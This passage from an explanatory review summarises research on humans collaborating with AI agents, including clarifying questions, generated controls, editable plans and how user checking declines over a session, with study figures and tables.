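| Mozannar and colleagues | The same questions | o4-mini, a stronger model | 30.3% correct | 42.6% correct |
| Shao and colleagues | Travel plans | Real users | Preferred in 14% | Preferred in 86% |
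| Shao and colleagues | Data analysis | Real users | Preferred in 26% | Preferred in 74% |
| Shao and colleagues | Reviews of related research | Real users | Preferred in 34% | Preferred in 66% |

CowPilot is a browser extension that shows the agent's next action for up to five seconds and carries it out unless the user objects. When the researchers tested it themselves, they took only 1.1 of the 7.5 steps in an average task, compared with 9.9 steps when they worked without the agent. They were right 89% of the time on their own. The combination did better than either the person or the agent alone, but its lead over the person was fewer than two tasks out of 27, and the researchers knew the tool far better than a customer would. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, the agent alone was right 4% of the time and the combination 81%, which was worse than the person alone. CowPilot fits the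 2024 meta-analysis because the person was much better at the task than either agent.

The Magentic-UI experiment tested its agent with two simulated users instead of real people. The questions came from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and some coding, and on which people score about 92%. One simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each question and was told to guide the agent without revealing the answer. It also supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one, which happened in 18% of tasks, so some of the 21.6-point gain may have come from the simulated user answering in the agent's place. The other simulated user had no plan but ran on o4-mini. When Mozannar and colleagues ran the whole agent on o4-mini with no user, it scored 42.5% on a separate set of GAIA questions, almost exactly what GPT-4o scored with o4-mini advising it. Upgrading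 the agent therefore seems to have helped about as much as giving it a more capable adviser.

Mozannar and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because real users can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks. But real users rarely have a written solution to consult, so the true benefit could be smaller.

Collaborative Gym tested 99 real people, in 50 sessions for each kind of task. After working with the agent, each person compared the outcome with one that a fully autonomous agent had produced from their opening request. This set-up favours collaboration, because the participants had helped to make one of the two results they judged and the autonomous agent had no information from the user beyond the first message. The win rates show that users got more of what they wanted, which is arguably what matters when planning a holiday, but they are weaker evidence of objective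 quality.

In tests by Shao and colleagues with simulated users who held hidden preferences, GPT-4o delivered 87% of travel plans within 30 steps when working alone but only 74% when working with a user, often because the agent ignored messages or repeated itself. The plans it delivered with a user were better, averaging 0.67 out of 1 against 0.59. If undelivered plans count as zero, the agent alone scores slightly higher, at 0.52 to 0.49. The same calculation gives a near tie on data analysis and a clear advantage for collaboration on reviews of related research (0.64 to 0.56).

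### Tests with newer models

GPT-4o is more than two years old, and later agents need less help. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested GPT-5 with an expert who watched it work in the code editor VS Code and took over when it went wrong. On the harder tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 26.7% to 73.3%, and the weaker Qwen2.5-VL's rate rose from 6.7% to 66.7%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15 tasks. With GPT-5, the expert spent about 48 seconds per task operating the editor, on top of the time spent watching. Across all the benchmark's software, experts took an average of 83 seconds to do a task of that level themselves, so it is not clear that the agent saved any labour.

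*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test, with 397 tasks and five older models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Working with a simulated user as an equal partner raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1's success rate on research proposals rose from 13% to 67%, but it solved three of 31 airline bookings with the user and five without. Llama 3.1 8B did not improve. GPT-4.1 also played the user and judged the results, which may have favoured models from the same family.

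These two tests give conflicting evidence on whether stronger models need people less. In *ProSoftArena* the weaker model gained more from help, whereas in HAS-Bench the weakest gained least. The results probably differ because the tests involved different kinds of help. The expert in VS Code did part of the work by hand, and a better agent leaves less of that to do. The simulated users in HAS-Bench mostly supplied information, approval or feedback, which is of no use to a model that cannot act on it. As models improve, doing part of the work for them should become less valuable, while giving them information, approval or feedback may become more valuable, at least until they can find the information elsewhere.

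The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5, from 2025, so they don't measure how much a person adds to the best agents of late 2026. *UpBench* (2025), which used real freelance jobs, found that agents succeeded at many jobs they had first failed after they got expert feedback and a second try. No group retried without feedback, so we can't tell how much the feedback helped.

More capable models may be better at judging when to involve a person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, put an agent and a person in a maze where either could reach the target and the agent decided who moved. When the person had no advantage, models that could reliably solve the maze alone almost always chose to move themselves. When the person had the shorter route, these models handed over about 80% of the initial decisions. A low rate of human involvement can therefore be a sensible division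 of labour. But the person's advantage in the maze came from their starting position, whereas in ordinary work it is often something only the user knows.

### What a person can add to a more accurate AI

In the bird and hotel-review experiments, the person judged the same photograph or text as the AI and could contribute only a second opinion. A traveller or an employee, however, usually knows things the AI does not. In one HAS-Bench task, a customer asks for the cheapest flight the following day. The fully autonomous agent keeps the original business-class cabin. The agent that can ask questions learns that the customer wants economy, which no improvement in searching for flights would have revealed.

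The size of this effect does not depend on how accurately the AI does the task as stated. Suppose an AI correctly carries out 96% of fully specified requests, but in 30 of every 100 requests the user leaves out something important, which the AI guesses correctly half the time. The AI then satisfies about 82 of 100 users. If it made no mistakes on fully specified requests, that number would rise to 85. If it instead asked a question that always brought out the missing detail, the number would rise to 96. By answering the question, users add about 14 successes without checking the AI's work.

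Users add both facts and preferences. In a study of Magentic-UI with 12 real users, one participant noticed that the agent had assumed they did not live in Washington state when it looked up aquarium prices. Participants also often edited the agent's plan, usually to reflect their own preferences. Margondai and colleagues distinguish deciding what counts as success from the skill of verifying output. They argue that lack of practice may erode the skill of verifying, but it is less obvious that it would erode people's ability to say what they want.

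Goals also change once people see results. In Collaborative Gym's data-analysis sessions, the agent did most of the coding and interpretation, while users mainly contributed new questions. An agent that had only the first request could not have answered those questions. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 handled specific corrections better than interruptions that forced them to replan.

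The two models did worst on tasks that required them to ask for missing information, because they tended to commit to a first guess. GPT-5 had the same weakness in *ProSoftArena*. When it had to request help instead of having an expert step in, it asked about once for every three of the harder tasks, and its success rate reached only 33%. It may therefore be better for users to volunteer what they know. On HAS-Bench's coding tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 39% of the time alone, 52% with a user as an equal partner and 64% when the user also volunteered relevant information at a set point. Across coding and research, volunteering information led to success on 27 tasks that the equal partnership had failed, but to failure on 13 that it had solved.

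## Letting people say what they want before work starts

An AI can work carefully and still deliver the wrong thing if the request left something out or the AI misread it. Clarifying questions and generated options bring out details the user did not state. Users can also select part of a document to show exactly which part they mean, and the AI can restate the request to show how it understood it. Some of these tools save time, and most people like them. The evidence that they improve the finished work is weaker, because study participants have usually rated the results themselves.

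### Clarifying questions

In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B wrote a function that also put everything in lower case and removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The user objected, but the final code was still wrong. A version of the model trained to collaborate began by asking how the user wanted to split the text and handle errors, and its code passed every test.

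Wu and colleagues blame standard training for the shortage of such questions. It rewards each reply on its own, so an answer that looks complete scores higher than a question. Their method scores a reply by what happens next. During training, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The score is the average, across these simulated continuations, of:

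task success + engagement − length penalty

A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1, and the penalty grows with the amount of text, up to 1. A question can score well if the user's answer leads to a better result, even though the question achieves nothing by itself.

The researchers then had 201 crowdworkers write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model with an instruction to ask clarifying questions, or the trained model. Of the participants who used the trained model, 57% rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original. Their satisfaction was also 17.6% higher, and they spent 10.4% less time.

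People also spent 15.6% less time with the trained model than with the one that was only told to ask questions. The instruction alone therefore made people about 6% slower than no instruction. One participant complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over."

In normal use, asking a question can delay a draft that would have been good enough. This drawback would not show up in the study, because every conversation had to last at least eight turns and nobody could take a good first draft and stop.

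The quality ratings came from participants, but tests with simulated users measured success directly. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11.0% with the instructed model to 13.0% with the trained one, and the share of correct maths answers rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The gains were modest, and the small model failed most of the tasks either way.

Training the model to ask also produced more needless questions. Wu and colleagues took a version trained on coding conversations and tested it on a separate set of questions, some ambiguous and some clear. The original model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions and 10% of the clear ones, compared with 53% and 28% for the trained model.

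How much this matters depends on how often requests are ambiguous. If 20 in every 100 are, the trained model would ask about 7 more useful questions than the original and about 14 more needless ones, so users would answer three extra questions for each extra ambiguity the model caught. If half of all requests were ambiguous, the number would fall to about one and a half.

GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in the same test. It asked about only 15% of the ambiguous questions, though it also rarely asked about clear ones. Newer agents can also ask too rarely, as GPT-5 did in ProSoftArena. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes the coding agent Claude Code as asking clarifying questions "sporadically".

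### Options that come with the answer

A clarifying question holds up the work until the user replies. The chat assistant in *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (Drosos, Williams and colleagues, 2025) avoids this wait by generating a short form of buttons, checkboxes and text fields for each request. It fills in the form with its guesses about what the user wants as default values, and answers straight away.

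Someone who asks about a spreadsheet formula might get a basic explanation with controls for the level of detail and the learning objective. If the user changes the objective from applying the formula to troubleshooting it, the assistant rewrites the explanation. Users can also request a missing control, such as one for the answer's format, and pin controls to keep them for the rest of the session.

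These options let users express preferences they did not think to mention. Many people who would never type "explain this so that I can fix it" will recognise that aim when they see it on a button. But the form reflects the AI's idea of what might matter, so a user who needs something else still has to notice that it is missing.

Sixteen knowledge workers tried the generated controls and a fixed set of controls on tasks such as understanding code. They found the generated controls slightly more demanding, with an average rating of 3.6 on a scale from 1 (the generated controls took more work) to 7 (the fixed controls did), where 4 meant equal. They reported no clear difference in how rushed or annoyed they felt.

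Drosos and colleagues did not compare either condition with a plain chat window, because people in an earlier survey had strongly wanted control over AI responses. Their experiment can help a designer choose between the two kinds of control, but it cannot show that either is better than typing a follow-up message.

Microsoft, where the work originated, now offers the system to developers as Promptions. Its *Promptions* page reports a "strong preference" for the generated controls in studies with 38 professionals. However, 38 people answered the survey that Drosos and colleagues ran before the experiment, and only 16 people compared the two sets of controls.

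### Pointing at the part to change

Some requests are clear about the change but not about where to make it. A writer who wants a synonym for one particular "ran" in a long passage has to describe its location, and the AI may replace the wrong word or rewrite the whole passage.

*DirectGPT* (2023) lets the user click on a word and type "synonym" to replace it. The software sends the model the surrounding text with a gap where the selected word was, asks it to rewrite only that word, and puts the reply in the gap. The rest of the text cannot change, even if the model misinterprets the request. Users can also drag objects into a request, for example to draw a line from one petal of a flower to another. They can reuse an earlier request by clicking a button.

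Twelve people edited stories, JavaScript code and simple drawings with DirectGPT and with a replica of ChatGPT. Both used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Average per task, unless stated | DirectGPT | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 56 seconds | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| Number of prompts | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Words per prompt | 6 | 20 |
| Tasks that reached the three-minute limit | 8% | 35% |
| Closeness to the target, rated by participants out of 5 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
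| Usability score for the whole interface, out of 100 | 92 | 53 |

The time saving is large enough to be convincing even with 12 people (95% confidence interval 49 to 71 seconds). The true difference is probably larger, because the time limit cut off far more of the chat tasks. People were still 46 seconds faster when the model's response time was excluded, so most of the saving didn't come from spending less time waiting for the model.

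Participants also found DirectGPT's work easier to check. After a chat reply, they had to read the whole text to make sure nothing else had changed, which one called "basically impossible".

The benefit was smaller for code. Participants saved 27 seconds, but their results were not clearly closer to the target. Code already has names and a structure that people can use to point to a specific part, as in "the first inner for loop", while a paragraph or a drawing often does not.

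The tasks suited the tool because participants were copying a target, so they already knew what they wanted, and because three of every four tasks involved changing particular parts. For the rest, such as putting a whole story into the future tense, participants typed an ordinary request without selecting anything. All of them were experienced with programming and ChatGPT. A newer model would misinterpret fewer descriptions, which should narrow the gap, but people would still have to write them.

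### Repeating the request back

Clarifying questions depend on the AI noticing that something is unclear. If the AI restates the request, the user can compare that interpretation with what they meant and catch a misreading the AI has not noticed. The mistake about Super Bowls in Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet experiment was found this way.

The restatement has to match what the AI will actually do. DirectGPT uses a simple visual restatement. The parts the user selected or mentioned pulse while the model works, so a user who sees the wrong part pulsing can stop the model. But if the user asks it to turn every circle blue except one, the circle that pulses is the one that should stay the same. *DirectGPT* suggests having the model first list the elements it is going to change, so that the interface can highlight those instead.

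Liu and colleagues' add-in avoided this problem by translating the code that had just run into a description. This made the description more faithful, but users saw it only after the AI had acted. A restatement before work starts can prevent a wasted job, though the AI may still depart from it. Tools for data analysis often go further and let users edit the AI's assumptions directly.

A restatement also takes time to read, and a user who confirms it without reading gets no protection from it. It is most useful when it is short and states the choices the user left open, since repeating what was already clear gives the user more to skim.

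### Whether control helps or only feels helpful

People may like these tools because they get better results or simply because they like being in control. Research on algorithm aversion helps separate these two reasons. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than they do, especially after seeing it make a mistake.

In a working-paper version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey offered people forecasts from a statistical model. In two of their experiments, participants predicted how 20 students had ranked on a maths test and earned a bonus for accuracy. The model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Some participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and relying on their own, while others could adjust each forecast within a limit. In another experiment, people ranked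 US states by their number of air passengers.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with hourly bike rentals. In all four experiments, far more people chose the model when they could adjust it.

| Experiment | Total participants | Limit on adjustments | Chose the model when they could not adjust it | Chose the model when they could |
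|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores | 288 | 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, air passengers | 1,040 | 5 ranks | 47% | 75% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, test scores again | 816 | 2 percentiles | 47% | 68% |
| Bohlen and colleagues, bike rentals | 280 | 50 bikes | 51% | 74% |

The amount of control made little difference. In the second test-score experiment, 68% of people who could adjust the forecasts by up to 2 percentiles chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 5 and 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10. People with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

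Being able to adjust the forecasts improved accuracy in the test-score experiments because more people used the model, which was more accurate than they were, and not because they made good adjustments. Bohlen and colleagues found a similar pattern. The average error was 128 bikes among people who had to take or leave the forecasts, 110 among those who could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 among those who saw every forecast and could change it freely. The model's average error was about 80. Control helped people who would otherwise have ignored the model, but on average they would have done better to accept its forecasts unchanged.

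More freedom to adjust a model can cancel the benefit. In the air-passenger experiment, one group could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. Although 77% of the group chose to use the model, the group's forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who could not adjust it at all. A company that measured only adoption would have counted this version as a success.

The kind of control may matter too. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, distinguished control over the outcome, such as adjusting a forecast, from control over the process, such as choosing how to build the model. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. Offering both kinds of control worked no better than offering one. Their replication only partly confirmed the earlier results on outcome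 control, so the size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests.

These results may not carry over fully to language models. The forecasters had the same information as the statistical model, but people making a request often know things the AI does not. Control over a request is therefore more likely to improve the result. It is also riskier, because one mistaken instruction can spoil a whole document, while a limit of 2 percentiles on adjustments caps the harm from a bad one.

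Controls that do nothing are a more direct test of whether the feeling of control is enough. *The illusion of control* (2018) gave people a slider that supposedly filtered their Twitter feed by popularity but only shuffled it. The slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, found a far smaller effect among 762 US adults. Participants had a working slider, a fake slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest estimated difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. One reason is that only 28% of people with the fake slider used it during their minute with the feed. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. The effect was also small in follow-up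 experiments with 123 regular Twitter users.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* similarly reports that, across 17 experiments with 10,825 people, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. Fake controls can please some users, but the effect seems too small and unreliable to explain a result like DirectGPT's, where people also finished their tasks in half the time.

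### When a question is worth its interruption

For a designer, the choice is often between asking first and producing a draft that the user can correct. Asking is worthwhile when:

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

When an AI guesses wrong about what a user wants, the user has to spend time noticing and repairing the mistake, and a mistake that nobody notices can do harm. If the AI asks first, the user has to deal with some needless questions along with the useful ones.

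Suppose a question takes the user 20 seconds to answer, and without it the AI would guess wrong 30% of the time. If the user can correct a short paragraph in 40 seconds, asking saves an average of 12 seconds of correction, which is less than the 20 seconds spent answering, so the AI should just write the paragraph. If a wrong guess would instead lead a research agent to write a long report about the wrong country, and the user would lose 15 minutes reading it and starting again, the same question saves an average of four and a half minutes.

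A quick draft works well when mistakes are easy to spot and undo, such as the wrong tone in an email. It also helps people who can't say what they want until they see an example. Their reaction to a sample paragraph may reveal more about what they want than a choice between a "warm" and a "professional" tone. Generated options suit this work because the user gets an answer immediately and can see which guesses to change.

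Asking a question first is better than starting with a draft when the work is long, expensive or hard to reverse, or when a mistake would be hard to see. For example, a sales total for the calendar year looks as plausible as one for the financial year, so a user who wanted the financial year may never correct the mistake. Faster models produce drafts sooner, but a 20-page report still takes the user as long to read.

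A general instruction to ask more questions is a poor way to apply this rule, because conversations with the instructed Llama model were slower. An assistant could ask only about the choices where a wrong guess would waste the most work or cause the most harm, and make reasonable guesses about the rest. If it displays those guesses beside the result, the user can correct them without answering a question about each one.

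## Letting people edit the AI's assumptions, plans and steps

Once a request is clear, some interfaces show how the AI has decided to carry it out and let the user change those decisions. In controlled studies, people felt more in control with these interfaces than with plain chat or with an agent that did everything in one pass, but their results were not clearly better. Reading a plan helps people catch some errors, but they also approve flawed plans that look sensible, and they sometimes make good plans worse.

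### From a request to editable steps

In one task from the data-analysis experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, people had to find the five highest-rated Nivea products in a table of supermarket products. The table listed several Nivea sub-brands, and the ratings needed cleaning. An AI might wrongly assume that the brand column always reads exactly "Nivea" and that the ratings column holds only numbers. Its plan might be to filter by brand, sort by rating and keep the top five, and its actions would be the code that does this. An analyst who saw the assumptions could correct them before any code ran, but might not notice the errors from the final five products alone.

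The two tools that Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared with chat differ in how much they show at once. The phasewise tool lays out the assumptions, plan and code for the whole task, so users can see where the work is heading but have more to read. The stepwise tool reduces the reading by showing one small goal at a time, but some users complained that they could not see what was coming.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar approach to scientific research. Its agent proposes a plan inside the researcher's document, and the researcher can edit each step and assign it to the agent or to themselves. The researcher can also change a step's output before later steps use it, for example by adding a paper the agent missed.

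### What an edit does to later steps

Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a tool needs a rule for what happens to the later steps when a user edits an earlier one. In both tools built by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, editing an early assumption made the AI regenerate everything below it. This kept the analysis consistent but discarded any edits the user had made further down. One participant was surprised to find a previous edit gone, and others avoided correcting early assumptions because they would have had to redo their edits to later steps. The tools saved the old version on a separate branch but did not carry its edits into the new version.

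If a user changed the code, the assumptions above it did not change, so the screen could describe an analysis that the code no longer performed. The model also seemed to ignore some edited assumptions when it wrote the code. Users therefore had to check whether an edit had taken effect and whether it had removed anything.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, an Excel add-in designed to make edits less risky. Pista carries out a task in steps and lets the user question or change each one. If an edit affects calculations that later steps rely on, Pista regenerates those steps on a new branch and keeps the original, so the user can switch between the two and compare them. In an earlier trial of a prototype without branches, five of eight people hesitated to edit because they could not predict what would change later.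 In the main study, 15 of 16 people used the branches.

Another option is to regenerate only the part that the user selects. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, broke plans on purpose, gave a language model instructions for repairing them, and ran the repaired plans on a set of maths problems. When the model rewrote the whole plan, 84% of the answers were right. When it rewrote only the selected part, 55% were right if it couldn't see the rest of the plan and 66% if it could. Whole-plan rewriting had its largest advantage when the repair was to merge parallel steps (76% against 2%) or add a missing step (86% against 13%). Rewriting one part left the other steps unchanged, but the new part often did not fit them.

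One participant in the same researchers' user study compared having the AI rewrite a whole plan to "rolling a dice", and worried that it would wreck the plan. In the repair tests, though, whole-plan rewrites kept at least 97% of the steps that should not have changed. The instructions in those tests named the exact steps to change, so a vaguer request may do more damage.

### More control, similar results

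The 18 people in the experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues all wrote Python and analysed data regularly. Each did two tasks with plain chat, two with the phasewise tool and two with the stepwise tool. All three tools ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers chose and altered the data so that the AI would fail. When they ran every task ten times on each tool beforehand, it failed every time. Participants knew they were supposed to find its mistakes. If they said they had finished but the answer was wrong, a researcher gave them a hint about the remaining problem and they carried on.

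| | Plain chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Tasks not completed in 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Average completion time | about 9 minutes | about 11 minutes | about 10 minutes |

Neither the number of hints nor the time differed significantly, and there were too few failures to compare. People completed 101 of 108 tasks that the AI had always failed on its own, so their involvement mattered, but plain chat already gave them enough control to correct the AI.

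The completion rate also overstates how well people did with each of the three tools. In 31 of the 108 attempts, people declared a faulty answer finished and went back to it only after the researcher gave them a hint. The participants were experienced analysts, and the researchers had told them to look for mistakes, so people in ordinary use might miss more.

The drop from 13 hints to 8 could still reflect a real benefit. If each hint counts as one faulty answer, out of 36 attempts with each tool, the stepwise tool reduced the share of faulty answers by 14 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 points worse to 35 points better, so the result is consistent with no benefit or a large one.

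Participants rated both new tools above chat for control and ease of checking, but did not feel more successful with them. The phasewise tool also left them more overwhelmed by information than chat did. Some preferred chat for steering. One found it hard to tell how editing an assumption would affect the output, but said of chat, "I know exactly how writing a prompt is going to affect it."

Sabouri and colleagues compared Pista with a version of the same agent that lacked Pista's special features, made all its changes in one pass and then summarised them. Both versions ran on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Twelve graduate students and four financial-analytics professionals did one spreadsheet task with each version. They met 53% of the task requirements with Pista and 50% without it, though a study this small could easily miss a worthwhile difference.

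More problems were found in sessions with Pista, an average of 2.12 compared with 1.75 without it. But the paper reports no significance test for this difference, and the count includes problems flagged by the tool as well as those people found themselves. Users wrote clearly shorter prompts with Pista, 13 words compared with 28, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again.

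People also explained the agent's work more fully after using Pista, making 4.4 relevant points on average, compared with 2.9. This may show better understanding, but they could also have been repeating the explanations Pista displayed for each step. Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in the work helps people catch errors they would miss when reviewing a finished spreadsheet. Several participants described catching errors this way, but the finished spreadsheets were not clearly better.

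Feng and colleagues ran a similar comparison of Cocoa and a strong chat baseline with 16 researchers. Cocoa made the agent easier to steer and was no harder to use. This is further evidence that editable steps help people feel in control, but it doesn't show that the research itself was better. Seven researchers who then used Cocoa in their own work for a week valued being able to divide the steps between themselves and the agent.

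### Editing the plan or supervising the execution

People can correct an agent's plan before it starts or its actions as it works. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both with 248 crowdworkers, split equally into four groups that took part in planning only, execution only, both or neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model than today's, and performed six everyday tasks in a simulation. People who took part in planning could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. People who took part in execution saw each action before the agent took it and could approve it, comment on it or replace it.

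The table gives the share of tasks with a correct result.

| Task | Agent's original plan | Fully automated | Supervised execution only | Edited plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
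| Flight booking | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Plan editing helped with the currency exchange. The customer wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions under one main step. The agent could take only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Users could fix this by splitting the step in two. Nobody got the right result without plan editing, but most people who could edit the plan left the flaw in place.

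Plan editing did significant harm on the alarm task. The original plan scored a perfect 5 out of 5, but the average score fell to 4.3 in one plan-editing group and 4.8 in the other, and fewer alarms were correct. Across all six tasks, editing lowered plan quality slightly but significantly. People deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them (394 times against 183), so they may have removed details that the agent needed.

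Supervising the execution helped with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who saw this choice could reject it, yet more than three-quarters of the trips were still wrong. He, Demartini and Gadiraju conclude that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. The evidence for this is thin, because people who only supervised the execution did no better on average than full automation and did worse on four of the six tasks. Neither kind of involvement significantly changed overall accuracy.

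Taking part in planning increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising the execution also added to the workload. People became less confident in whichever stage they had worked on. The group with full automation was the most confident, although only 54% of its results were right. People in every group correctly judged whether a result was right or wrong about 65% of the time, so lower confidence did not come with better judgement.

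They seemed even worse at judging plans. Among people who could not edit the plan, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. But He, Demartini and Gadiraju counted trust as justified only when a plan scored 5 out of 5. The credit card plan scored 3 and still led to the right result 78% of the time under full automation, so trusting it was not unreasonable. Trust in the Japan plan counted as justified, even though that plan usually failed.

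People's judgements of the finished work are therefore better evidence of misplaced trust. In the fully automated group, only 6% of the Japan trips were correct, and 37% of people correctly judged whether theirs was.

### Whether visible steps reveal errors early

The main argument for editable steps is that people can catch a mistake before later work builds on it, and some study participants did. In one task set by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, the AI had to find popular Korean dramas with a single genre. A participant saw in the column statistics that some dramas had the genre "Unknown" and immediately edited the AI's assumption. One Pista user noticed a formatting decision they would not have thought to check in a finished spreadsheet.

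Some errors arise only when the AI carries out the plan, after the user has read it. In the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 235 of 717 tasks with a top-scoring plan ended in a wrong result, usually because the agent got a detail of an action wrong or failed to produce a valid action. Participants in the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues often wanted to see a result before they edited anything, partly because the plan did not explain how the AI would calculate something. One participant expected errors in the code even when the plan looked reasonable.

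Kazemitabaar and colleagues therefore suggest that the AI should attempt the whole task first and then let the user steer it in detail. In a similar proposal by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, the AI does a trial run in simulation and the user then decides whether to change the plan. Attempting the whole task first suits work that is easy to redo, such as an analysis on a copy of the data, but not a real payment, where the agent has to stop for approval before it acts.

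Other errors are in the plan, but people overlook them. The currency plan was neatly numbered and mentioned both transactions, so only someone who remembered the one-action rule would have seen the problem. One participant in that study found planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest showing the action that each step will trigger, so that the user would see two transactions in the plan but only one action. An agent that could take several actions per step would not have this flaw, so the task partly tests knowledge of an unusual rule.

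The benefit of catching errors also has to outweigh the harm people do by editing good plans. Plan editing raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average across the three flawed plans in the table, but lowered it by about 6 across the three correct ones. These averages are imprecise, but they suggest that plan editing becomes harder to justify as planners improve. He, Kim and colleagues had three models write 200 plans each. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read, GPT-4o mini wrote 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5 mini wrote 5.

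However, a better planner can still misjudge what a particular user wants. The tasks in *Plan-Then-Execute* had fixed right answers, and the requests contained most of what the agent needed, so people had little to add. Plan editing should be more useful to a researcher who knows of a paper the agent missed, or to a traveller who would rather take the train.

### Checking declines within a session

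Even people who can find errors may stop looking for them. He, Kim and colleagues asked 13 volunteers from one industry research lab, all of whom used language models at least daily, to correct plans written by GPT-4o. The interface drew each plan as a diagram of connected steps. Each volunteer answered four questions with a basic version of the interface, which let them comment on the whole plan or edit steps by hand, and four with a fuller version, which also let them comment on a selected part and have the AI merge or split steps.

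Both versions had editable plans, so the study cannot show whether editing helped, but it suggests that more ways to edit are not necessarily better. People got 71% of the answers right with the basic version and 64% with the fuller one, a difference of four answers out of 52. Direct editing took less mental effort with the fuller version, but people made more edits overall (an average of 45, compared with 30).

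He, Kim and colleagues report that trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale while checking declined, but the two trust ratings came from different questions, so they do not measure a rise. Before the session, people rated whether they trusted information from language models to be accurate. Afterwards, they rated whether they had trusted the AI to merge and split steps appropriately. A person could reasonably trust an AI more to tidy a diagram than to get facts right.

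The researchers saw participants check less as they worked, but did not count the checks. Early on, participants recalculated numbers and inspected the results of individual steps. Later, they often accepted answers that looked plausible, even though they had described themselves as people who usually verify what a language model tells them, with an average rating of 5.31 out of 7. The researchers attribute the decline to fatigue, in sessions that lasted between 70 and 171 minutes. Participants may also have been hurrying to finish or have come to rely on the tool.

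Comments in two other studies suggest that checking each step can make people less careful about the whole. One participant using the stepwise data-analysis tool "felt less need for validation" after inspecting every step. A Pista user trusted the agent more and so checked its work less thoroughly. Checking less afterwards is sensible if the earlier checks were careful, but people who have started to click through the steps may reach the end without having properly checked anything.

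Designers can reduce the number of steps that need attention. Pista bundles small operations and pauses only when the agent changes data or calculations, or makes a choice that affects later steps. He, Kim and colleagues suggest previewing what a revision will change and automatically warning users about problems such as a step disconnected from the rest of the plan. Neither study tested whether such features keep people checking for longer.

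### What people need to know to use the steps

Editable steps are useful only to people who can judge them. The analysts in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study relied mostly on reading the code, and one said "you have to know how to code" to verify the work. Still, 13 of the 18 asked the AI to explain code at least once. A novice could read the plain-language assumptions but might not notice when the code didn't match them.

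None of these studies was designed to test novices. The crowdworkers recruited by He, Demartini and Gadiraju were the closest to novices, though most had some experience with language models. Those who reported more experience with language models did not get more accurate results, and those with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether a task had come out right (a correlation of about −0.20).

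Editing can help novices in some settings. Sabouri and colleagues cite SQLucid, a system by Tian and colleagues that improved non-experts' accuracy by explaining database queries in plain language and letting them edit the explanations. Queries are usually short enough to explain piece by piece, so people can compare each explanation with what they asked for. An agent's plan can be harder to check because one line may stand for many actions, and a novice who approves it may not know what those actions will be.

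## Choosing when an agent stops for a person's approval

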